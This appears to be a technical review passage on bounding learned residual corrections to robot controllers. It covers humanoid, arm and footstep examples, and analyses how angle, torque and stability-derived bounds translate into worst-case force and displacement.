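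Many humanoid corrections shift joint position targets, because learned humanoid controllers usually already output them. The bound is then an angle, and the PD gain determines how much torque it allows. A limit of 5° allows a change of 4.4 N·m at a gain of 50 N·m/rad and 17.5 N·m at 200 N·m/rad. If the correction jumps from −5° to +5° in a single control step, the torque changes by twice as much. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) describes a second, later limit that caps the torque at what the actuator can deliver. That cap applies to the total torque, so a correction can still use up torque that the baseline needs.

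An angle limit does not always limit how far the joint moves. The frozen controller that raises the robot to its feet in *Elastra* sets its target relative to the joint's current angle, $q_{\text{des}} = q + s_0 a$, where $a$ is the controller's output and $s_0$ a scaling factor. With a correction $\delta$ added, the PD law gives

$$\tau = k_p(s_0 a + \delta) - k_d\,\dot q.$$

The current angle $q$ cancels out because the target moves with the joint. At a gain of 50, a constant correction of 5° adds 4.4 N·m whether the joint has moved 5° or 50°. The bound on $\delta$ is therefore effectively a torque limit, even though $\delta$ is an angle.

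*ResMimic* (Zhao, Ze and colleagues, 2025) used this entry point to teach a G1 to handle objects. Its baseline is a network trained on about 42 hours of recorded human motion, with no information about objects. A second network receives the object's position and speed and adds a correction to all 29 joint targets. Across four tasks, including kneeling to lift a box and lifting a chair, the average success rate was 10% for the baseline alone and 92.5% with the correction, tested in a different simulator from the one used for training.

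Retraining the baseline reached only 7.5%, but the retrained network still received no information about the object, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of a separate correction. With the corrected controller, the real G1 robot used its torso as well as its arms to carry a 4.5 kg box, although its wrists are rated for about 2.5 kg. Zhao and colleagues started training with corrections close to zero but describe no hard limit on them afterwards, so the corrections could override the baseline.

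Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyTray*, trained a G1 to walk with loose objects on a tray, and compared two entry points on the same frozen walking controller. One version adds a scaled correction to the joint targets. The other changes the signals inside the frozen network, using

$$y_i' = y_i(1 + \gamma_i) + \beta_i,$$

where $y_i$ is a signal in one of the network's layers and a second network computes $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$. In simulation, the object had to stay upright on the tray for 20 seconds:

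| Test | Baseline alone | Correction to joint targets | Correction inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on command | 47.4% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Pushes on the robot | 9.1% | 73.4% | 84.6% |
| Pushes on the object | 25.2% | 71.3% | 74.6% |

The version with the best results is also the hardest to bound. Its settings limit $\gamma_i$ to between −3 and 3, so the factor $1 + \gamma_i$ can range from −2 to 4. A signal can therefore quadruple or change sign within the limit, and no simple calculation converts this limit into one on angle or torque. When the robot is pushed, this version does 11 percentage points better than joint-target corrections, but a designer would have to weigh that improvement against losing a limit that can be checked. The tests on the real G1 were demonstrations. For example, the robot carried a wine glass filled with water and kept its payload upright after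 a kick.

### Reference motions

Yan et al. and Sun et al. added corrections to recorded joint angles and sent the result straight to a PD law, so in effect they corrected joint targets. If a balancing controller follows the corrected reference motion instead, the robot can depart from that motion when following it exactly would make it fall.

In *Compliant GMT*, Parsuram, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to make a G1 yield when someone pushes its hands. Their baseline follows recorded motions and normally resists a push. They found it difficult to correct the reference in physical units, because small changes to the trunk's reference speed often made the robot start walking. Even a tight bound in metres per second would have done little to prevent this.

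They instead corrected the 64 numbers with which the baseline encodes a motion. A tanh function limits each correction, and a learned gate can reduce it to zero. This gave better behaviour, but the limit no longer has a physical unit, so nobody can tell from it alone how far a hand might move or how hard it might press.

Parsuram and colleagues therefore measured stiffness by pushing the hands of a simulated standing robot and dividing each force by the displacement it caused. The measured stiffness followed the commanded stiffness across the full training range of 40 to 600 N/m. When the simulated robot danced beside a rigid wall, it pressed on the wall less hard than it did under two stiffer controllers. These results describe typical behaviour in the tested situations and do not set an upper limit on force.

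In another simulated test, the robot had to walk to a box and lift it, and a 60 N force pulled on the robot early in the walk. With the correction, the robot succeeded in 46 of 50 trials, compared with 28 of 50 for the original baseline. Part of this gain may come from retraining the baseline to withstand external forces before the correction was added.

Early versions of the correction made the arms oscillate. Stronger penalties on rapid changes did not remove the oscillation and made the robot yield less well. The researchers then penalised corrections that reinforced the joint's existing motion. Limiting the correction's size is not enough to prevent oscillation, since a small push at the right moment in each swing can keep it going.

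### Footstep locations

Shifting a foothold is an intuitive correction for a walking robot, and the bound is easy to picture. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Guided Residual Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Narrow-Path Traversal*, an article that earlier had the title *Traversing the Narrow Path*, used it to walk a G1 along a beam. A planner based on the linear inverted pendulum proposes each foothold. Once per step, a network reads a height map of the ground ahead and adds a forward shift, a sideways shift and a rotation:

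$$u_{\text{final}} = u_{\text{init}} \oplus \text{clip}(\Delta u, -S, S), \qquad \Delta u = (\Delta x, \Delta y, \Delta\psi).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the shift and rotation are applied in the robot's own frame, and $S$ contains a separate limit for each of the three components. A second learned controller, which runs 100 times a second, moves the foot to the final target. The researchers trained this controller first, on flat ground, with random changes of up to 5 cm and 20° in its targets, which exposed it to shifted footholds before the correction was introduced. Without these random changes, success in simulation fell from 100% to 50%.

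With the practised controller but no foothold correction, the simulated robot completed 15% of its runs. On a real beam 20 cm wide and 3 m long, the full system succeeded in all 20 trials. These trials are strong evidence that the system works on that beam, but they are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

The main failure during training shows a weakness of bounding only the correction. When the robot's heading swung from side to side, the planner's proposed foothold drifted towards the edge of the beam. Even at its limit, the correction could not bring the foothold back, and the foot landed off the path. Safety depended on the position of the final foothold, but the bound limited only its distance from the proposed one. A tight bound is therefore safe when the baseline proposes a good foothold, but it can stop the correction from fixing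 a bad one.

A foothold shift also affects balance more than its size suggests. In the pendulum model, if the centre of pressure stays at $p$ for a step lasting $T$ seconds, the capture point ends at

$$\xi(T) = p + (\xi_0 - p)\,e^{\omega T}.$$

Moving $p$ by 5 cm therefore moves the final capture point by $5\,(e^{\omega T} - 1)$ cm in the opposite direction. With $\omega = 3.3$ per second and a step of 0.4 seconds, this is about 14 cm. The next step can compensate if there is room to place the foot, but a narrow beam has little room to either side.

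### The rest position of a virtual spring

Impedance control can also attach its virtual spring to the robot's hand. The hand's target is then the spring's rest position, or *impedance equilibrium*. If a wall stops the hand 2 cm short of the target and the stiffness is 500 N/m, the hand presses with 10 N. Moving the target 1 cm further into the wall adds 5 N. Limiting how far the target can shift therefore also limits the change in steady force, provided the stiffness is known and the controller follows the spring law.

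Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Compliant Policy*, applied this to a Franka FR3 arm that flips boxes and cubes with a single pushing tool. The arm uses *admittance control*, which measures the contact force and calculates the motion that a spring-mounted mass would make in response:

$$M\ddot x + D\dot x + K(x - x_{\text{ref}}) = F_{\text{ext}}.$$

Here $x$ is the pose of the tool, $x_{\text{ref}}$ the rest pose and $F_{\text{ext}}$ the measured contact force. A frozen policy trained from demonstrations chooses the rest pose and one of two stiffness levels. The correction shifts only the position part of the rest pose, so it cannot raise the stiffness the policy chose.

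The corrected policy succeeded in all 40 deliberately hard trials on the real arm, which involved misplaced objects, shoves and heavier, more slippery objects, while the baseline succeeded in 35. If the policies were equally good, all five failures would fall to the same one about 5% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is good but not conclusive. The average peak force in the cube task fell from 10.0 to 8.5 N. Jiang and colleagues achieved this reduction by penalizing high forces during training and using a separate force stop. They give no numerical limit for the shift, so nobody can calculate the largest force it could add.

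Even with such a limit, the spring formula would apply only to steady contact. When a hand strikes a surface, the peak force depends on the hand's speed and the surface's stiffness. An effective mass of 2 kg moving at 0.1 m/s into a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m produces a peak of about $0.1\sqrt{2 \times 50{,}000} \approx 32$ N, excluding any force from the virtual spring.

### CompliantWBC: a 5 cm edit on a 70 kg humanoid

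Do, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantWBC*, brought this entry point to a humanoid twice as heavy as the G1. The robot should yield when something pushes its hands, elbows or pelvis, and keep its balance while doing so. Each body part, or link, has a virtual spring with a target

$$x_\ell(f) = x_\ell^{\text{ref}} + K_\ell^{-1} f_\ell,$$

where $x_\ell^{\text{ref}}$ is the link's normal position, $K_\ell$ its stiffness and $f_\ell$ the external force on it. At 250 N/m, a push of 25 N should move the link by 10 cm.

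The robot has no sensor that measures this force. A network estimates it from recent joint positions, speeds and torques, and the estimate $\hat f$ goes into a base policy that outputs joint targets. In simulation, where the true force is known, the researchers rewarded the base policy for placing each link close to $x_\ell(f)$. They then froze both networks and trained a correction to the spring's rest position:

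$$\Delta x_\ell = \epsilon_x \tanh(u), \qquad \epsilon_x = 5\ \text{cm},$$

where $u$ is the raw output of the correction network. They give the limit as $\|\Delta x_\ell\| \le 5$ cm. If the tanh acts on each of the three axes separately, as is usual, the limit applies per axis and a diagonal shift can reach 8.7 cm.

The base policy has no input for a shifted spring position, so the correction reaches it as a change in the estimated force:

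$$\tilde f_\ell = \hat f_\ell + K_\ell\,\Delta x_\ell.$$

Substituting this into the spring law shows that the two forms are equivalent:

$$x_\ell(\tilde f) = x_\ell^{\text{ref}} + K_\ell^{-1}\hat f_\ell + \Delta x_\ell = x_\ell(\hat f) + \Delta x_\ell.$$

The remaining steps produce the torques:

$$q^{\text{des}} = \pi_{\text{base}}\big(\text{prop},\, q_d,\, \{x_\ell(0)\},\, \tilde f\big), \qquad \tau = K_p(q^{\text{des}} - q) - D_p\,\dot q.$$

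Here "prop" stands for the robot's measurements of its own body, $q_d$ for the joint angles of the commanded motion, and $x_\ell(0)$ for the link positions without any external force.

The correction is useful because the force estimate has a consistent error. The median estimate was 2.35 times the true force between 1 and 5 N, nearly right between 10 and 25 N, and 20% too low above 100 N. The median error in direction was 33° for the weakest pushes and 19° for those above 100 N. The robot therefore tends to yield in roughly the right direction but by the wrong distance, which shifting the rest position can fix.

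If the correction really compensates for estimation error, it should help much less when the base policy receives the true force. Do and colleagues tested this in simulation with 100 runs of each combination, using the same 100 situations every time:

| Force given to the controller | Correction | Position error (cm) | Joints near their torque limit | Mean edit (cm) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
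| Estimated | Off | 3.81 | 1.56% | – | 94% |
| Estimated | On | 2.58 | 0.93% | 2.1 | 98% |
| True | Off | 2.44 | 1.02% | – | 97% |
| True | On | 2.31 | 0.89% | 0.4 | 98% |

The position error is the distance between the pushed link and where an ideal spring would put it under the true force. With the estimated force, the correction reduced this error by 1.23 cm, which is 90% of the improvement that using the true force would have brought. With the true force, the correction reduced the error by only 0.13 cm, and the mean edit shrank from 2.1 to 0.4 cm. This is good evidence that the correction mostly does what its designers intended, and few residual controllers have been tested so directly.

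The success rates are less informative, because the difference between 94 and 98 successes in 100 runs could easily be chance. The gap to other controllers is larger. A stiff motion-following controller succeeded in 59% of runs, and the researchers' version of GentleHumanoid, an earlier method with springs only in the upper body, succeeded in 91%. When nothing pushed the robot, the error in following the commanded motion was about 8% higher with the correction, although this is no larger than the variation between runs.

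In demonstrations on the real humanoid, an operator controlled the robot remotely while it withstood pushes, wiped a board, squatted under a load and helped carry a 100 N bar. Do and colleagues describe the behaviour as consistent with the simulations but report no success rates or contact forces from these tests.

### Whether 5 cm limits the contact force

Do and colleagues argue that because the stiffness is fixed, the correction's effect is "upper-bounded by an explicit virtual-target shift times the stiffness". They do not give the stiffness values of their robot. GentleHumanoid uses 5 to 250 N/m, so 250 N/m is a reasonable illustration, and 2,000 N/m shows what a much stiffer setting would allow:

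$$250 \times 0.05 = 12.5\ \text{N}, \qquad 2{,}000 \times 0.05 = 100\ \text{N}.$$

The same 5 cm thus allows eight times as much force on the stiffer spring. Stiffness also determines how much estimation error the correction can make up for. If the true force is 100 N and the estimate is 80 N, the missing 20 N requires an 8 cm correction at 250 N/m, which exceeds the limit along one axis, but only 1 cm at 2,000 N/m.

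These figures limit the change in the force estimate that enters the base policy. They would also limit the change in steady contact force if a controller followed the spring law exactly, as the admittance controller on the Franka arm is designed to do. The humanoid's base policy is instead a neural network that learned to imitate the spring's behaviour, so adding 12.5 N to its input can change the force at the hand by more or less than 12.5 N.

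Suppose that in one posture the base policy shifts the elbow target by 0.01 radians for each extra newton in its input. A 12.5 N edit to that input then shifts the target by 0.125 radians. With a PD gain of 100 N·m per radian, the elbow torque changes by 12.5 N·m, which is 25 N at the end of a half-metre forearm. If the policy reacts three times as strongly in another posture, the same edit produces 75 N. These sensitivities are invented for illustration, but Do and colleagues report no measurements that would rule them out.

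For a single joint, the missing quantity is the largest change in the target per newton of input, $L$. If it were known, the immediate change in torque would satisfy

$$|\Delta\tau| \le k_p\,L\,K_\ell\,\epsilon_x,$$

with $\epsilon_x$ the largest edit along one axis. If edits along several axes or links affect the joint, their contributions have to be added. Even this would cover only the first moment after the edit, because the robot then moves and the base policy reacts to its new posture. The base policy's own errors, and impacts with hard surfaces, come on top. The average position error of 2.58 cm does not fill the gap either, since it describes typical behaviour and not the worst case.

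The researchers also point out that the edited force is an input the base policy was trained with. This makes wild reactions less likely than with an unfamiliar kind of input, but the edited values can still fall outside the training range. At 2,000 N/m, an edit could change the force estimate from zero to 100 N when nothing is touching the robot.

To test the claimed bound, a tester would have the robot press against a fixed plate with a force sensor, first without the correction and then with the correction held at its limit in each direction. The tester would repeat this in different postures and at different approach speeds, and record the largest change in measured force. The same measurement should be compared with the contact-force limits in safety standards, which apply to the force on a person's body rather than to a value inside the controller.

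## Setting how large the correction may be

Most designers find the bound by trial. They train with a few values and keep one that gives a high success rate. This works well for finding a bound that helps with the task, but it doesn't tell them how far a faulty correction could push the robot. To find that out, they have to work out how the baseline responds to the worst correction the bound allows. For one joint, this takes a few lines of algebra. For a six-joint arm, Kim and colleagues derived a bound from the baseline's input-to-state stability, but it was too tight to be useful and they had to loosen it.

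### Ways to limit a correction

Three kinds of limit are common. With $u_i$ the network's raw output for joint $i$ and $s$ the limit, they are

$$\delta_i = s\tanh(u_i), \qquad \delta_i = \max(-s, \min(s, u_i)), \qquad \delta = u\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{s}{\|u\|}\right).$$

These are tanh scaling, clipping per joint and clipping the norm, where the norm $\|u\|$ is the length of the whole list of outputs taken as an arrow. They treat the same output differently. Suppose a network asks for 3 N·m at one joint and 1 N·m at another, and the limit is 1 N·m:

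| Limit | Correction (N·m) | Norm (N·m) | Angle of the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1 | 3.16 | 18° |
| Tanh scaling | 0.995, 0.762 | 1.25 | 37° |
| Clipping per joint | 1, 1 | 1.41 | 45° |
| Clipping the norm | 0.949, 0.316 | 1.00 | 18° |

Tanh scaling and clipping per joint both change the correction's direction, because they reduce large components more than small ones. In contact work, a correction meant to slide a part sideways could end up pressing it down almost as hard as it pushes it sideways. These limits also allow a larger total correction on a robot with more joints. If all 29 joints of a humanoid reach their limit at once, the correction's norm is 5.4 times the limit for one joint. Clipping the norm avoids both problems, but it lets a single joint's correction be as large as the limit for the whole robot.

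*Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) clips the norm of the correction at 0.3 for an arm on a wheeled base. Because the command combines different kinds of motion, the software first puts every component on a common scale from −1 to 1. The 0.3 has no physical meaning until it is converted back into metres and degrees for each component.

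Tanh scaling is smooth, which helps training, but it is almost flat for large inputs. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that inputs of 3 and 5 give nearly the same output, so the random variation needed for exploration has little effect there. To address this, the paper clips the input before applying tanh. In *ForceRFT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used tanh to limit each of six components of a gripper's movement. They trained the network to imitate the nearest allowed correction whenever a person corrected the arm by more than the limit.

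A *rate limit* restricts how much the correction may change from one step to the next. At 50 steps per second, a limit of 0.2 N·m per step allows a change of 10 N·m per second. A correction bounded at ±5 N·m then takes at least one second to go from −5 N·m to +5 N·m.

Penalising large corrections during training discourages them but does not limit their size. In the peg-insertion experiments with the UR5 arm, Iavorskaia and colleagues subtracted 0.005 times the squared norm of the correction from the reward. A correction of size 1 therefore reduced the reward by 0.005, while success added 10. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, such a correction raised the expected reward if it increased the chance of success by more than 0.05 percentage points. The penalty also no longer applies once training ends.

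### Bounds found by trial

In *Policy Decorator*, Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) studied how sensitive training is to the bound. They froze networks that had learned from demonstrations and added a correction of the form $\alpha\tanh(u)$. Their eight simulated tasks included stacking cubes, pushing a chair and turning a pen in a robot hand. Without a bound, random exploration often ruined tasks that needed precision, so the robot had few successes to learn from.

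Policy Decorator reports that a bound that was too small reduced the final success rate, and one that was too large slowed training. Between these extremes, the exact value had little effect on final success. Bounds from 0.03 to 0.1 led to similar success rates in cube stacking, as did bounds from 0.1 to 0.5 in chair pushing. The paper recommends starting near the typical size of the actions in the demonstrations and adjusting from there.

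The chosen bounds ranged from 0.03 to 0.8. For the pen task, the bound was 0.2 when the network received exact positions and 0.8 when it received camera images, with the same type of baseline. The hand and the pen were the same in both cases, so the fourfold difference reflects what worked in training rather than how much correction the hand could safely tolerate.

Researchers still use the numbers from these 2024 results. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, took their scaling factors from *Policy Decorator* and give 0.1 as a typical value. After they added a normalisation step to the network that estimates future reward, training worked about equally well across all the factors they tried. This is useful for safety because a designer who sees a similar result can choose the smallest factor with little loss in performance.

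Choosing a bound by success rate alone can also make it too loose. In *ADAPT* (2026), a humanoid carries out motions described in text. A constrained correction raised the success rate from 80.4% to 98.4%. Without the constraint, the rate reached 99.7%, but the robot stayed up partly by ignoring the motion it had been told to perform. *PiHand* (2026) reports a similar effect for hands that pick up objects. Loosening the bound beyond a certain value barely improved success, and the policy began to use both hands for nearly every grasp, unlike the people it had learned from.

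*SUN* (2026), a system that automates much of robot training, includes written rules for adjusting the bound. Under its rules, if the success rate collapses after a peak, the correction should be introduced more slowly and, if necessary, its final size should be reduced. If there is no collapse or instability, clipping should not be tightened, and it can be loosened where it seems to limit success. The rules are sensible for training, but they don't account for the baseline's stability margin.

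Bounds found by trial can be large. In *Elastra*, a simulated G1 had to stand up on mattresses and trampolines. The bound was 0.33 radians (19°) per joint for a baseline trained to stand up, and 0.85 radians (49°) for one that follows recorded motions. At an illustrative PD gain of 100 N·m per radian, these bounds let the correction change the torque by up to 33 and 85 N·m. The larger change is most of the torque that the G1's knee motor can produce.

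In *Elastra*, the correction raised the stand-up controller's success rate across ten surfaces from 44.1% to 72.5%. On one of the softer mattresses, the rate rose from 25% to 94%. With the motion-following baseline, the success rate from new starting positions rose from 19% to 45%. *Elastra* gives only one bound for each baseline and doesn't compare it with smaller ones, so it's unclear whether a bound half as large would have done as well. On a rigid floor, the stand-up controller succeeded in every trial with or without the correction, which suggests that a designer could at least tighten the bound there.

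A tight bound can also leave the correction too weak to fix some problems. On the wheeled robot with the norm limit of 0.3, the correction reduced failures from 10 to 1 in 20 trials of placing an object, and from 11 to 2 in 20 trials of sweeping up litter. But in a longer task that involved driving between two tables, small errors in the base's position sometimes put the object out of the arm's reach, and the wheels began to stick, which no correction within the limit could make up for.

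A limit relative to the baseline's command does not account for the robot's surroundings. *RESETTLE* (2026) describes a check that discards corrections out of proportion to the baseline's command, but states that the check does not guarantee collision avoidance. If the baseline moves the hand to within 1 cm of a shelf, even a 2 cm correction can cause a collision.

### How far a bounded torque can move a joint

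Consider one joint that the baseline holds at its target with a spring of stiffness $K = 100$ N·m per radian and a damper of strength $D$. The correction can be any torque $u$ of up to 5 N·m:

$$I\ddot\theta + D\dot\theta + K\theta = u, \qquad |u| \le 5,$$

where $\theta$ is the deviation from the target and $I$ the inertia. A constant correction of 5 N·m shifts the joint by $\theta_s = 5/100 = 0.05$ radians, or 2.9°. It is tempting to take this as the largest possible shift, but a correction that changes direction in time with the joint's own swing can move it much further.

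How much further depends on the *damping ratio*, $\zeta = D/(2\sqrt{KI})$. At a ratio of 0 the joint swings forever, and at 1 it returns to rest without overshooting. In between, a joint released at a distance $A$ from its resting position swings through it and stops at a distance $qA$ on the other side, where

$$q = e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}.$$

At a damping ratio of 0.7, $q$ is only 0.046, but at 0.1 it is 0.73, so each swing is almost three quarters as large as the one before.

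Now suppose the joint has just stopped at a distance $x$ on the negative side, and the correction switches to +5 N·m. The resting position moves to $+\theta_s$, which is $x + \theta_s$ away. The joint swings past it and stops at a distance

$$x' = \theta_s + q\,(x + \theta_s)$$

on the positive side of the target. There the correction switches to −5 N·m, and the same thing happens in the other direction. The swings grow until $x' = x$, which gives

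$$x_{\max} = \theta_s\,\frac{1+q}{1-q} = \theta_s \coth\!\left(\frac{\pi\zeta}{2\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right).$$

At a damping ratio of 0.7, the largest shift is 0.055 radians (3.1°), barely more than a constant push would cause. With the same stiffness and bound, the largest shift at a damping ratio of 0.1 is 0.32 radians (18°), almost six times as much.

No other signal within the bound produces a larger deviation. The joint's deviation at any moment is a weighted sum of all past torques, and the weights change sign every half swing. The sum is largest when every past torque was at its limit and had the same sign as its weight, which is the switching pattern just described. Control engineers call the ratio of largest output to largest input the peak-to-peak gain. *Minimizing transients via the Kreiss system norm* (2023) gives the general theory. For larger systems, *Computing Bounds on L∞-induced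 Norm for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2022) constructs a signal that produces a large output by choosing, at each moment, the input that makes a Lyapunov function rise fastest. For the joint, with its energy as the Lyapunov function, this input is full torque in the direction of motion, which leads to the same pattern.

The swings build up quickly. With an inertia of 1 kg·m² and a damper of 2 N·m per radian per second, the damping ratio is 0.1 and each half swing takes about 0.32 seconds. Starting from rest, the joint reaches 0.09, 0.15, 0.20, 0.23 and 0.25 radians in successive half swings, reaching four fifths of the worst case in 1.6 seconds. A network can cause such swings without being adversarial, as the oscillating arms in the early experiments of Parsuram and colleagues showed.

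Limiting the correction's rate of change to 10 N·m per second reduces the worst shift from 0.32 to about 0.10 radians. The correction can then change by only 3.2 N·m in half a swing, so it can no longer reverse fully in time with the joint. The limit also slows the correction's response to a sudden push or a slipping part.

A designer can choose the bound by starting from the largest acceptable shift and solving for the correction. To keep the joint within 0.1 radians of its target, a correction with no rate limit can be up to 9.1 N·m at a damping ratio of 0.7, but only 1.6 N·m at 0.1. The calculation should use the loaded robot's damping ratio, because picking up an object that quadruples the inertia halves the ratio. A drop from 0.7 to 0.35 raises the worst shift under a 5 N·m bound from 0.055 to 0.095 radians.

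This formula covers one joint with a linear spring and damper and a motor that responds instantly. In a whole arm, moving one joint exerts torques on the others and the inertia changes with posture, so a general bound needs a different method.

### Deriving a bound from the baseline's stability

Kim and colleagues' baseline controller for a six-joint arm combines an MPC with a *disturbance observer*. The observer compares the torque that a model predicts for the measured motion with the torque the motors applied, and treats the difference as a disturbance to cancel. Its noise filter also removes most of any disturbance faster than about 1.8 cycles per second from its estimate. The learned correction $d_{\text{rl}}$ should cancel the part the observer misses, called the residual disturbance $d_{\text{res}}$.

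Their bound depends on how far the arm is from its intended motion. This error, $x$, consists of six joint-angle errors and six joint-speed errors. They use the cost of the MPC's best plan as the Lyapunov function $V$. Within some operating region, they assume that $V$ lies between two increasing functions of $\|x\|$, that the cost of each step is at least $c_x\|x\|^2$, and that the slope of $V$ is limited by $\gamma_0$.

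Without any disturbance, and with the usual condition on the end of the plan, the cost then falls at each step by at least

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) \le -c_x\|x_k\|^2.$$

The residual disturbance pushes the arm away from the state that the plan would have reached. Because the slope of $V$ is limited, this adds at most $\gamma_0\|d_{\text{res}}\|$:

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) \le -c_x\|x_k\|^2 + \gamma_0\|d_{\text{res},k}\|.$$

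This is the ISS property of the baseline. The controller removes cost in proportion to the square of the error, while the disturbance adds cost in proportion to its own size. (The disturbance is a torque and the error is not, so in practice $\gamma_0$ also has to include the conversion from one to the other.)

Next, the designer chooses a radius $r$ within which the error should settle. The two effects balance at $\|x\| = r$ if the residual disturbance is

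$$\bar d = \frac{c_x r^2}{\gamma_0}.$$

The derivation treats $\bar d$ as the largest disturbance that the baseline has to handle. With the learned correction switched on, the arm feels $d_{\text{res}} - d_{\text{rl}}$ instead of $d_{\text{res}}$, so the cost does not rise as long as

$$\gamma_0\|d_{\text{res}} - d_{\text{rl}}\| \le c_x\|x\|^2.$$

The robot cannot measure $d_{\text{res}}$. In the worst case, the correction adds to the disturbance when it should cancel it, and then the two sizes add up:

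$$\|d_{\text{res}} - d_{\text{rl}}\| \le \bar d + \|d_{\text{rl}}\|.$$

It is therefore enough to require $\gamma_0(\bar d + \|d_{\text{rl}}\|) \le c_x\|x\|^2$. Inserting $\bar d$ and solving for the correction gives the bound:

$$\|d_{\text{rl}}\| \le \rho = \frac{c_x}{\gamma_0}\max\big(\|x\|^2 - r^2,\, 0\big).$$

The software enforces this limit by clipping the correction's norm, which needs no optimisation and takes almost no computing time. It switches the correction off when the error is smaller than $r$. At larger errors, the baseline reduces the cost more per step, so the network may make larger corrections.

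Kim and colleagues estimated $c_x = 9.65$ and $\gamma_0 = 2.02$ in simulation and chose $r = 0.05$. At an error of 0.1, which they consider typical while the arm is recovering from a disturbance, the bound is

$$\rho = \frac{9.65}{2.02}\,(0.01 - 0.0025) \approx 0.036\ \text{N·m}.$$

The correction has to cancel disturbances on the order of 1 N·m, so the proved bound would allow only a few per cent of the torque needed.

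### The price of a looser bound

They therefore multiplied the bound by 3.5 and capped it at 3.0 N·m:

| Error $\lVert x\rVert$ | Proved bound (N·m) | Bound in use (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Even the looser bound allows a correction of 1 N·m only once the error reaches 0.25, so the correction can't be strong when the error is very small. Speed errors count towards the 0.25, however, and they can be large while the arm is moving fast.

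Two arguments have been made for loosening the bound. The first is that the states in which the baseline reduces the cost function least are generally not those in which a disturbance does the most harm, so combining the two worst cases is too pessimistic. The second is that the network has learned to cancel the disturbance, so it is unlikely to push in exactly the wrong direction. The first argument concerns the arm and the baseline, and it could justify a larger bound if both quantities were measured state by state. The second assumes that the network works properly, but the bound was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

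Kim and colleagues are open about the cost. If the correction can add up to $\rho_{\max}$ in the wrong direction, the radius to which the error provably returns grows from $r$ to

$$r' = \sqrt{r^2 + \frac{\gamma_0\,\rho_{\max}}{c_x}} = \sqrt{0.0025 + \frac{2.02 \times 3.0}{9.65}} \approx 0.79.$$

That is 16 times the original radius. The formula depends only on the cap, so raising the factor from 3.5 to 35 would make the bound reach its cap sooner but would not change the guarantee.

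An error of 0.79 could mean that one joint is 45° from its intended angle while all the speeds are right. A point half a metre from that joint would then be about 39 cm out of place. Under the original radius of 0.05, the same point would be at most 2.5 cm off. On the real arm, the average error along a circular path was 18.5 mm with the correction and 25.7 mm without it. The guarantee alone would allow much larger errors than those observed.

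The larger radius still assumes that the observer misses no more than $\bar d$, about 0.012 N·m with these constants. During training, the disturbances on three of the joints had amplitudes of 0.2 to 2.0 N·m, and part of them was too fast for the observer. If the observer misses 1 N·m, the same inequality gives a radius of 0.46 even when the correction is zero, and 0.92 when the correction adds its full 3.0 N·m in the wrong direction. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the radius depends on the actual disturbance, and describe $r$ as the error below which the correction switches off, not as a guarantee of accuracy.

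### Testing the bound with a hostile policy

In a test of the bound, the trained network was replaced with a policy that always pushed as hard as it could in the direction of the disturbance. The error grew far beyond that of the baseline alone when the correction was unbounded, but stayed within the theoretical limit when the bound was applied. This is a much stronger test than running the trained network, which rarely makes large mistakes, and anyone who builds a bounded correction could use it.

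A harsher test is still possible. Pushing along the disturbance is the worst case in the single-step inequality, but over many steps, pushing along the joint's own motion can be worse because it builds up a swing, as in the one-joint example. The state-dependent bound could make that swing easier to build, since it allows more torque as the error grows. A tougher policy would choose at each step the permitted torque that raises $V$ the most, and the tester would run it in many postures and with different loads.

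In another test, they applied a disturbance that gradually became stronger. The bound grew with the error and always left enough room to cancel the disturbance. Without the factor of 3.5, it would have been too small for most of the run, which supports their choice of factor on performance grounds. They also found that the bound made training more stable.

### What the guarantee depends on

A proof of this kind needs the smallest value of $c_x$ and the largest value of $\gamma_0$ anywhere in the operating region. Kim and colleagues instead used the 10th and 90th percentiles of values recorded in simulation. The baseline therefore removed less cost than the proof assumes in a tenth of the recorded steps without disturbance, and the ISS inequality can fail in up to a tenth of the disturbed steps. Using the true extremes would lower the bound further. If the smallest $c_x$ were a fifth of the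 value they used and the largest $\gamma_0$ were twice the value they used, the proved bound at an error of 0.1 would fall from 0.036 to 0.0036 N·m.

The larger radius also makes the size of the operating region more important, but that region is assumed to exist and is not calculated. A ball of radius 0.05 around the intended motion may well fit inside it, but one of radius 0.79 may not.

The assumption about the cost of each step is also questionable. Kim and colleagues say it holds by construction because the cost is quadratic, but their cost penalises the gripper's position error, the joint speeds and the torques, and does not directly penalise errors in the joint angles. An arm with six joints can hold its gripper at the same point in many postures, so its joint-angle error can be large while the position term is zero. Adding a small penalty on joint-angle errors would fix this.

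The error $\|x\|$ combines angles in radians with speeds in radians per second. An error of 0.79 could therefore mean that one joint is 0.79 radians out of position, or that every joint is in position but one is moving 0.79 radians per second too fast. These are very different hazards for a person standing next to the arm. Measuring the angles in degrees would change which errors count most without changing how the arm behaves. Separate limits for angles and speeds would be easier to interpret.

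The last step of the derivation also proves slightly less than it seems to. At the bound, the worst correction leaves $V$ unchanged, so the cost doesn't rise, but nothing forces it to fall. To guarantee a decrease, the designer can hold back a fraction $\eta$ of what the baseline removes:

$$\rho = \frac{c_x}{\gamma_0}\max\big((1-\eta)\|x\|^2 - r^2,\, 0\big).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $V$ falls by at least $0.1\,c_x\|x\|^2$ per step, and the proved bound at an error of 0.1 shrinks only from 0.036 to 0.031 N·m. Even then, $\|x\|$ can rise for a time while $V$ falls. The error ends up in a region defined by a level of $V$, and that region can extend beyond the radius $r$.

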